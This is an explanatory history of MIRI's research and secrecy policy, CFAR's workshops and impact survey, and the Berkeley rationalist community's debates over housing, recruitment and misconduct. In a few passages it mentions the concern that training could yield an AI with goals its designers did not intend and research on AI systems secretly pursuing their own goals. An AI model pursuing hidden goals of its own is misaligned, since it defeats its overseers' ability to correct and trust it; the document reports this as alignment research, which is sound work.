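In its December 2017 appeal to donors, MIRI (2017) announced a plan to hire about ten research staff over two years, mostly software engineers. It expected its budget to rise from $1.9 million in 2017 to $2.8 million in 2018 and $3.5 million in 2019. Before this plan, it had mainly wanted mathematicians who could work largely independently. Now it also wanted programmers to run experiments, and it had already hired a former Google engineer and the former lead architect of a search company.

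Spending grew faster than the team. By November 2018 MIRI had gained only two research staff, but it expected to spend about $3.5 million that year, the amount it had planned for 2019. MIRI said donors had given more than it expected and it had used some of the money to recruit more widely. It still thought ten hires was ambitious but achievable.

The new research began from a worry about gradient descent, the method behind most modern AI, which repeatedly makes small changes to the numbers inside a neural network to reduce its errors. Soares compared this to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but it produced people who care about other things and use birth control. In the same way, training might produce a capable machine whose goals differed from those its designers had trained it for.

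MIRI therefore looked for another foundation for capable AI, one that people could understand from the start. Its staff wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language with close links to mathematical logic. Soares called the research "blue sky" and warned that most outsiders would see no practical use in it. MIRI also thought it needed to hurry, because many of its staff were alarmed by how fast machine learning was advancing.

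### Nondisclosed by default

In November 2018 MIRI announced a policy it called "nondisclosed-by-default", under which it would keep most new results private unless it saw a specific reason to release them, usually a benefit to safety. A year earlier, it had said it aimed to share its insights with leading AI developers.

Soares argued that a better understanding of alignment might also help people build more powerful AI. Some discoveries carry little risk of this. Interval arithmetic, for instance, keeps track of rounding errors but does not make computers faster. Probability theory was central to the development of machine learning, although it is not enough by itself to recognise images. MIRI could not tell in advance which kind of discovery it would make, and while it could publish a result later, it could not take back one it had already published.

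The policy was also meant to help researchers think. Soares and others had noticed that they avoided ideas that might be dangerous to publish. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. Writing for outsiders also took time, and Soares doubted that many people would benefit from half-finished ideas when machine learning researchers had no use even for logical induction.

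MIRI expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks. It would be harder to recruit, to get feedback from other scientists and to show donors that its work deserved support. Bensinger (2018) shared the announcement on LessWrong in *On MIRI's new research directions*, and readers there disagreed about whether the policy was worth these drawbacks. Ben Pace thought secrecy was a very bad way to build a field, but sensible for an organisation that cared only about research progress. Donald Hobson worried that young people who might join MIRI in five years needed its current work to learn from. A reader planning a dissertation on related problems expected to find it frustrating to duplicate insights that MIRI already had, but thought the policy might still be beneficial. David Manheim drew on experience in biosecurity to support one of MIRI's arguments, since researchers in that field also have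 to separate what they think about from what they discuss.

The policy's largest drawback was probably the loss of outside judgement. Open Philanthropy's 2016 review was based mainly on written papers, and its 2017 funding increase was due largely to one expert's opinion of logical induction. From late 2018, outsiders could not assess MIRI's main line of research in this way unless MIRI chose to show it to them. Open Philanthropy, MIRI's largest funder, still made the 2019 and 2020 grants after the policy began. Those grants are evidence of its confidence in MIRI, but outsiders can learn little from them about how the private research was going.

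MIRI still published some of its research. Hubinger, Garrabrant and others wrote "Risks from Learned Optimization", on how training can produce a system with its own goals. In 2020 Garrabrant published a new mathematical model of agency, and Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel developed a theory of reasoning for cases where the truth may not be among the possibilities the reasoner has considered. MIRI cautioned that its public work was not representative of its research as a whole.

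In December 2020 Soares wrote that the private project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort, and some staff who had worked on it were leaving. He did not know whether MIRI had carried out the research badly, whether the problem was too hard, or whether the theory was wrong. Because most of the work was private, other researchers could not settle the question or learn much from the failure.

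The 2016 reviews dealt with agent foundations, which MIRI continued to research on a smaller scale, so this verdict does not directly confirm them. But the reviewers' doubts about the relevance of MIRI's work to deep learning have held up well, as the leading AI systems of 2026 are still neural networks trained by gradient descent. MIRI remained pessimistic about other groups' approaches to alignment, and it no longer expected any technical research, including its own, to succeed in time. In 2023 it turned mainly to policy and public communication, seeking an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

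### What CFAR taught

CFAR wanted to improve people's reasoning and help some of them work on the world's most important problems. From 2016 it concentrated on AI risk. The argument for this focus was that AI safety was so new and uncertain that someone slightly better at choosing what to work on, or at noticing a mistake, could achieve much more. Few people worked on it, they had no established career path, and they could easily spend years on the wrong problem.

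CFAR taught a technique called goal factoring, in which people break an activity down into the goals it serves and look for better ways to meet each one. CFAR (2017) gave the example of Benya Fallenstein, who attended a workshop in July 2013. MIRI had discussed hiring her, but she felt unable to leave her doctoral programme in Vienna. In a conversation with a CFAR staff member soon after the workshop, she worked out why leaving felt so bad, realised that she could fix the problems and made plans to join MIRI. She became the lead researcher on agent foundations.

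Taylor came to a workshop in January 2015 planning to do machine learning research at Google. According to CFAR, she spent much of the workshop thinking about her career, using goal factoring and talking to staff and other participants, and decided to join MIRI instead. Soares guessed that MIRI would probably not have had a machine learning agenda without her.

CFAR thus helped recruit the leaders of both of MIRI's research agendas. But Fallenstein had already worked with MIRI, and Taylor already belonged to the rationalist community, so CFAR seems to have done more to help them decide than to introduce them to the subject. Other former participants described similar benefits, such as becoming more willing to consider unusual careers or able to think about existential risk without feeling overwhelmed.

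MIRI and CFAR also recruited together. Their summer fellows programme for people interested in agent foundations took 30 fellows in 2018. Their "AI Risk for Computer Scientists" workshops lasted four and a half days and combined discussion of AI risk with CFAR's material on reasoning. Shlegeris admitted only people he thought were probably good enough for a technical job at MIRI, though the workshops were not just for hiring. Researchers from the two organisations also met for several days in November 2017, because both were trying to understand good reasoning, CFAR by studying how people make decisions and MIRI by using mathematics.

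### The 2017 impact report

By June 2017 CFAR had 894 alumni. It surveyed them about what they were doing and how CFAR had affected it, and roughly half replied. CFAR's staff read the answers and counted someone as having increased their expected impact if their current path seemed high-impact and substantially better than their old one, and if CFAR seemed to have played a significant role in the change. Donors generally counted only if they gave at least $5,000 to effective charities.

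CFAR counted 159 people, including a few it added after talking to them. Fifteen had worked or collaborated with MIRI, 19 had worked at other AI or effective altruism organisations, and 13 had worked for CFAR or the summer programmes linked to it. The largest group, 32 people, had given money. Another 28 had taken steps towards a career in technical AI safety but did not yet have a job or track record in it. CFAR was therefore measuring its own staff's expectations, many of them about work people had not yet done.

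Among the people CFAR counted, 29% reported that they had moved to the San Francisco Bay Area because of CFAR, compared with 7% of the others. These figures do not show that the workshops or the move made people more effective. CFAR noted that people especially excited about rationality and effective altruism might have been more likely both to move and to have a high impact. Some may also have moved because they had already found high-impact work. MIRI, for example, required people on its most exciting projects to be in Berkeley.

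CFAR's definition of the groups also made a difference between them likely. CFAR counted people only if they had changed direction with its significant help, and anyone who had moved house because of CFAR was more likely to meet that condition. It put about a quarter of respondents in the other group because their answers gave too little information. It also had no comparison group of similar people who had never attended a workshop, so it could not show what its alumni would have done otherwise.

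CFAR tried to fill this gap by interviewing some of its most successful alumni. It asked them what they would probably be doing if they had never encountered CFAR, and wrote profiles of 22 of them. All 12 who worked directly on AI safety had known about the subject before they came, and for eight it had already been a major focus. CFAR had also recognised most of the 22 as especially promising when they arrived.

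The same problem affects CFAR's finding that its special AI programmes increased participants' impact about 3.3 times as much as its ordinary workshops did. Those programmes attracted people already interested in AI safety, so the difference may have come partly from who attended. The interviews make it plausible that CFAR changed some careers, but the survey cannot show how many. CFAR also concluded that many of its effects depended on its place in the rationalist and effective altruist communities, where participants made friends and heard about jobs.

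## The dispute over living and working in one community

Berkeley's rationalists and AI safety researchers often lived near one another, and many shared group houses, often with colleagues or other members of the community. CFAR regarded friendships within the community as part of what made its training effective. But from about 2016, people in the community argued publicly about whether anyone should move to the Bay Area to be part of it, and whether living and working so closely together helped the work at all.

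### Ward Street and the winter solstice

In July 2017 the blogger Scott Alexander, who was about to move to California, told his readers that Ward Street was becoming the centre of rationalist life in Berkeley. He advertised a three-bedroom house there for $4,100 a month, according to LessWrong, or about $1,370 a room. He hoped people close to the community would rent it, so that as many of them as possible could live near each other.

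In her August 2017 essay *The Craft is Not The Community*, Sarah Constantin wrote that the residents had several shared houses and the beginnings of a system for helping members in need and settling disputes. They were also planning a baugruppe (a housing block that its future residents commission together) and a centre for children who learn without a set curriculum. Constantin had friends as neighbours on her street, which she thought hardly anyone else of her generation had.

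The community also held meetups and an annual winter solstice celebration, a secular evening of songs and speeches. According to one account quoted on LessWrong, the theme of a Bay Area solstice was the loneliness of newcomers. People kept arriving because they had heard about a community, then found a "tiny number of well-connected people" whom everyone else was trying to see.

Berkeley REACH, one of two 2018 projects that tried to improve local life, was a community space for rationalists and effective altruists. Its organiser took on the financial risk personally. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity that supports the movement's local groups, turned down a request for funding because more established groups with clearer results had applied in the same round. The organiser thought this was reasonable, but Zvi Mowshowitz, a New York blogger, disagreed because the sum was a small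 risk for the charity and a much larger one for an individual.

In April 2018 BERI announced the other project, the Bay Area X-risk Community Initiative ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). Anna Salamon of CFAR ran it as a BERI volunteer. According to Timelines Wiki, the announcement included no specific activities, and the initiative was short-lived. BERI was giving CFAR and MIRI hundreds of thousands of dollars at the time, so local organisations had far more money for research and training than for looking after the people they attracted. A blogger who wrote as Benquo objected that a community should not recruit people if it lacked the means to take care of them.

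### The case for moving to Berkeley

A 2018 post quoted on LessWrong called moving to the Bay Area one of the best things a person could do about existential risk. Moving there gave people access to jobs at organisations that shared their aims, hundreds of like-minded people with whom they could start new organisations, and ideas that were hard to get anywhere else. Another community member thought that in-person conversations, for instance at CFAR workshops, had moved far ahead of anything on the community's blogs.

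Raymond Arnold, a LessWrong writer who was driving across the country to join the community in 2017, gave a more personal reason. On his visits to the Bay Area, people had treated saving the world as an ordinary thing to attempt, and this had changed his life.

A few months later, Arnold (2018) wrote up several conversations with Andrew Critch, BERI's founder, in *"Taking AI Risk Seriously" (thoughts by Critch)*. Critch expected serious changes from AI within about ten years and thought there were too few people he could hand a complicated task to. Some did not understand the politics between organisations, others did not keep up with the technology, and he thought learning both took full-time attention. He advised anyone with three years' savings to quit their job, study AI full time, work out what needed doing and do it.

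Arnold found this "a little extreme" and added several conditions. The savings had to be enough to live on comfortably, though the study might take only six months to two years. The advice suited people who could already direct their own work on vague problems and who were not in the middle of something equally important. Critch would have liked major donors to pay for such study, but it was expensive and they would struggle to tell who deserved the money. People who used their own savings would at least better understand changes that would affect them.

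A critic thought this was a poor way to grow a field. It would select people who had savings and could stand to work alone for a long time, and lose other talented people. Much of what researchers knew was not in print, so newcomers who studied alone would miss it. They would also carry all the risk while others got most of the benefit. The critic saw no reason to train AI safety researchers so differently from physicists.

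Arnold replied that the advice was for a small number of people and that the field should also build up mentoring and training. The field had too few mentors to offer everyone a better route. This was a fair defence of Critch, but others were already trying to build that route. In early 2018 the AI Safety Camp was taking applications for several months of online group research, followed by two weeks together in Gran Canaria. The critic's preferred way of growing the field later proved practical. By November 2026, *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) listed many programmes that paid outsiders or covered their costs, most of which did not require a doctorate.

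Another reader of Arnold's post worried about Berkeley, where some depressed rationalists were already trying to follow this kind of plan. Doctoral students often burn out when their friends are also doctoral students and they all judge themselves by their research. The reader thought the same could happen to people whose whole social circle cared about AI risk, and advised them to study the subject far from that circle and keep their friends separate from their work.

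Living close together could also distort people's judgement. Since 2016 Arnold had shortened his estimate of the time until human-level AI from 25 to 100 years to perhaps 10 or 20. He admitted that much of the new estimate came from what intelligent people he respected seemed to believe. He wrote that there was a decent chance these people were in an information cascade, in which people adopt each other's opinions and take the agreement as evidence. AI has since advanced quickly enough to make his estimate look sensible, but his worry was still a good one, because people who hear the same view at work, at home and at parties can easily mistake the repetition for independent evidence.

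### Constantin's case for separating the two

Constantin valued the Berkeley community and wanted to raise children in it. She described its core value as "unconditional tolerance of weirdos" and thought it could become an accepting home for people who did not fit in elsewhere. But she thought it was bad at projects meant to achieve something outside it, and that running such projects and providing an accepting home required opposite rules.

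Constantin argued that a community exists for the particular people in it. It has to include them even when they are ill or difficult, and it cannot exclude someone's child for lack of talent. A research group, however, has to be able to reject people who are not good enough. "Tesla Motors and MIT don't have to take you in," she wrote, and they would not work if they did. She therefore advised people with goals outside the community to form small teams of the best people they could find, wherever those people lived. She said these teams should judge candidates by their track records, measure results objectively and publish or ship what they made. Constantin worked on drug development at a company unconnected to the community.

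She applied this to AI safety as well, arguing that the research needed the strongest possible computer scientists and that drawing most of them from one social group did not help. She thought the overlap also did little for the social group, since doing AI research does not make people better at babysitting or resolving arguments between housemates. She acknowledged that most people working on AI knew they needed expertise, and she still wanted the two groups to be friends.

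To support her argument, Constantin questioned whether the community made anyone more rational, because she remembered that rationalists did no better than other educated people on a test of cognitive bias. She then corrected herself, because LessWrong readers in a 2012 survey had done significantly better than the participants in the original studies. The survey does not show that the community caused the difference, since the community may have attracted people who were already good at such tests.

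A reader objected that the rationalists were partly a club, with shared ideas and standards, and not just neighbours. Constantin thought this might have been true around 2012 but no longer was.

Of the four organisations, CHAI came closest to following her advice. It worked through a university that admits students competitively, and it sent its papers to conferences whose reviewers had no connection with Berkeley's social life. MIRI depended more on the community. It had recruited the leaders of both its research agendas with help from CFAR workshops, and after November 2018 it published little of its main research. But MIRI also looked for recruits outside the community. A software developer in the Bible Belt with no contacts in the field replied to Arnold's post, and MIRI's recruiter, Matthew Graves, answered that MIRI's engineering jobs did not require much knowledge of alignment. He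 told the developer to get in touch too early rather than too late.

Local contacts helped to start some projects. Critch could set up BERI quickly because he already knew many of the researchers it would serve, and staff from MIRI and OpenAI wrote papers together. These examples are evidence for meeting often, but few required anyone to share a home. Fallenstein came from Vienna for a CFAR workshop, which lasted only a few days. Sharing a home reduced outsiders' trust, as with the household ties behind Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI. The technical advice on that grant may have been excellent, but outsiders could not easily tell how much the friendships had influenced it.

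### The effect on other cities

Mowshowitz accepted Constantin's description of Berkeley and was alarmed by it. He was in favour of warm friendships and cheaper shared housing, which he thought could keep people from burning out. But many of the people most able to reduce existential risk had gathered in Berkeley, and he feared that they were now learning from the culture there to live pleasantly instead of working on that problem. He also disliked Constantin's solution, which was for ambitious people to do their work elsewhere, because it would leave the community even less connected to its original purpose. He wanted the community to keep its own standards and to give the most honour to those who worked on that purpose. He lived in New York and relied on Constantin's account, and he acknowledged that people in Berkeley could better judge its accuracy.

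He knew more about how the moves to Berkeley had affected New York. Most of New York's leading rationalists had moved there, and he said their departure had caused the local group to collapse for years. The group had recovered, but then another two important members left for Berkeley and it nearly lost its only space.

In *The Berkeley Community & The Rest Of Us* (May 2018), Evan Gaensbauer, who organised the rationalist group in Vancouver, collected similar stories from other cities. He described Melbourne's community as second only to the Bay Area's before a generation of its leading members left at once. Helen Toner, who later sat on OpenAI's board, had told him she was uneasy about the departures. Seattle lost at least six members in less than two years, some of them organisers, and its reading group stopped meeting regularly for over a year.

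Immigration rules kept most of Vancouver's members in Canada, but the group still suffered because people came back from CFAR workshops enthusiastic, decided nothing similar was possible at home and became discouraged. All three groups had recovered by 2018. Vancouver's was doing better than ever, which Gaensbauer attributed to its members' decision to concentrate on developing their own group.

Gaensbauer also argued that the pattern was bad for Berkeley, even if the other cities existed only to supply it with recruits. Those cities were losing experienced people faster than they could train new ones, and if enough local groups failed, Berkeley would have nobody to replace its own members when they left.

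REACH's organiser replied to his post that the thriving Berkeley he imagined did not exist outside CFAR's workshops, and that people in Berkeley also felt low after a workshop ended. Gaensbauer largely agreed, since visitors mostly came for workshops and conferences and took home a flattering picture. A New York member described returning from a CFAR event in March and putting the energy from it into local meetups, which soon had new members and a second venue. This member's wife and several close friends had moved to New York from the Bay Area, so not everyone was moving towards Berkeley.

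Another reader compared the rationalists to the Mormons, who gathered in Utah before their religion spread, and suggested that new movements often need to gather in one place first. Gaensbauer thought people worried about AI could not wait that long. Mowshowitz still saw little point in building up a New York community if people in Berkeley would recruit its members, as someone had tried to do with him only the day before.

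These stories agree enough to suggest that Berkeley's growth hurt other groups. But they are the recollections of a few organisers, and Gaensbauer invited people from Melbourne and Seattle to correct him. Nobody counted how many people left, or compared what they did in Berkeley with what they would have done at home. CFAR's survey figures on people who moved cannot provide this information because of how CFAR defined its high-impact group. A researcher's departure could also be bad for Melbourne and good for AI safety, and the two sides disagreed partly about which mattered more.

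Newcomers faced high rents, and several people described loneliness, including one who wrote in November 2017 that friends who moved to Berkeley went quiet and came back seeming like different people. Other residents, such as Constantin, were happy. Here too, no survey shows which experience was more common.

### Later accounts of harm

Some of the most serious criticism came in October 2021, when Jessica Taylor, who had led MIRI's machine learning agenda, published an account of her time at MIRI and around CFAR. She wrote that secrecy and frequent talk of approaching catastrophe had put people under damaging pressure. According to Taylor, MIRI told researchers not to ask each other about their projects, and colleagues discouraged her from writing about when advanced AI might arrive. Alexander replied that she blamed the two organisations too much and a separate circle of friends too little.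 Taylor knew MIRI first-hand, but the dispute over causes was hard to settle because the same people belonged to several groups.

In November 2019 four masked protesters blocked the way into a retreat centre north of San Francisco where CFAR was holding an alumni event. They accused CFAR and MIRI of serious misconduct, including discrimination against transgender women. Police arrested the protesters. The protest is evidence of how bitter some people's relations with the organisations had become, but it is not evidence that the accusations were true.

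In 2023 TIME magazine reported on seven women with ties to effective altruism who described misconduct ranging from harassment to sexual assault. It interviewed more than 30 people, and other witnesses, messages or documents supported the women's accounts. Much of the alleged misconduct took place in the Bay Area. Several women said that men who controlled access to jobs had pursued younger women, and that friends and housemates had united against those who complained.

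Julia Wise, who handled such complaints at the Centre for Effective Altruism, told TIME that she had received about 20 a year, ranging from uncomfortable remarks to much more serious allegations. She acknowledged that harassment had occurred but questioned whether the movement was responsible, because sexual misconduct occurs throughout society and some of the accused were only slightly connected to effective altruism. The movement had no membership list, so she could not tell whether its rate was unusually high.

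The article covered effective altruism as a whole, including some events after 2019, so it is not a judgement of the four Berkeley organisations. The lack of a comparison rate also does not answer the women's point about overlapping roles. Someone who reports a colleague usually risks trouble at work, but if the colleague is also a housemate and a friend of grantmakers, the person reporting may lose their home and career too. Constantin had wanted to separate work from community to get better results, but doing so would also have given people somewhere else to turn.

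### The community in 2025 and 2026

The pandemic scattered many of the people who had gathered in Berkeley. In September 2020 members were discussing whether the whole community should leave, and MIRI was still considering new locations in May 2021. Those who stayed or returned came to rely on shared offices and event venues. A March 2023 post on LessWrong was about the closure of the Lightcone Offices, a shared workspace. That September, Lighthaven, a Berkeley campus for conferences and other events, opened for bookings, and FAR Labs announced a shared office for AI safety researchers.

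*Index of rationalist groups in the Bay July 2024* (2024) also made it easier for newcomers to meet the local community. The directory listed groups, so visitors no longer had to know one of the few well-connected people first. Its maintainers had updated it by June 2025.

In *Public hands*, Cassie Thornton (2026), an outsider to the community, described an evening at Lighthaven among soft-handed people with craft drinks who were having a very good time in a world of their own making. The piece is satirical and covers a single visit, but Mowshowitz had feared much the same thing nine years earlier.

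By 2026, more of the professional work was across the bay in San Francisco. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) announced an office there for the group, which studies whether AI systems will secretly pursue goals of their own. The group had three people in the office and planned to have at least ten by the end of the year. That October, Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) covered a picnic in the city where people discussed how to prevent an AI catastrophe. The guests came from start-ups, large technology companies, research non-profits and activist groups, a much wider mix than the circle that had gathered around Ward Street.
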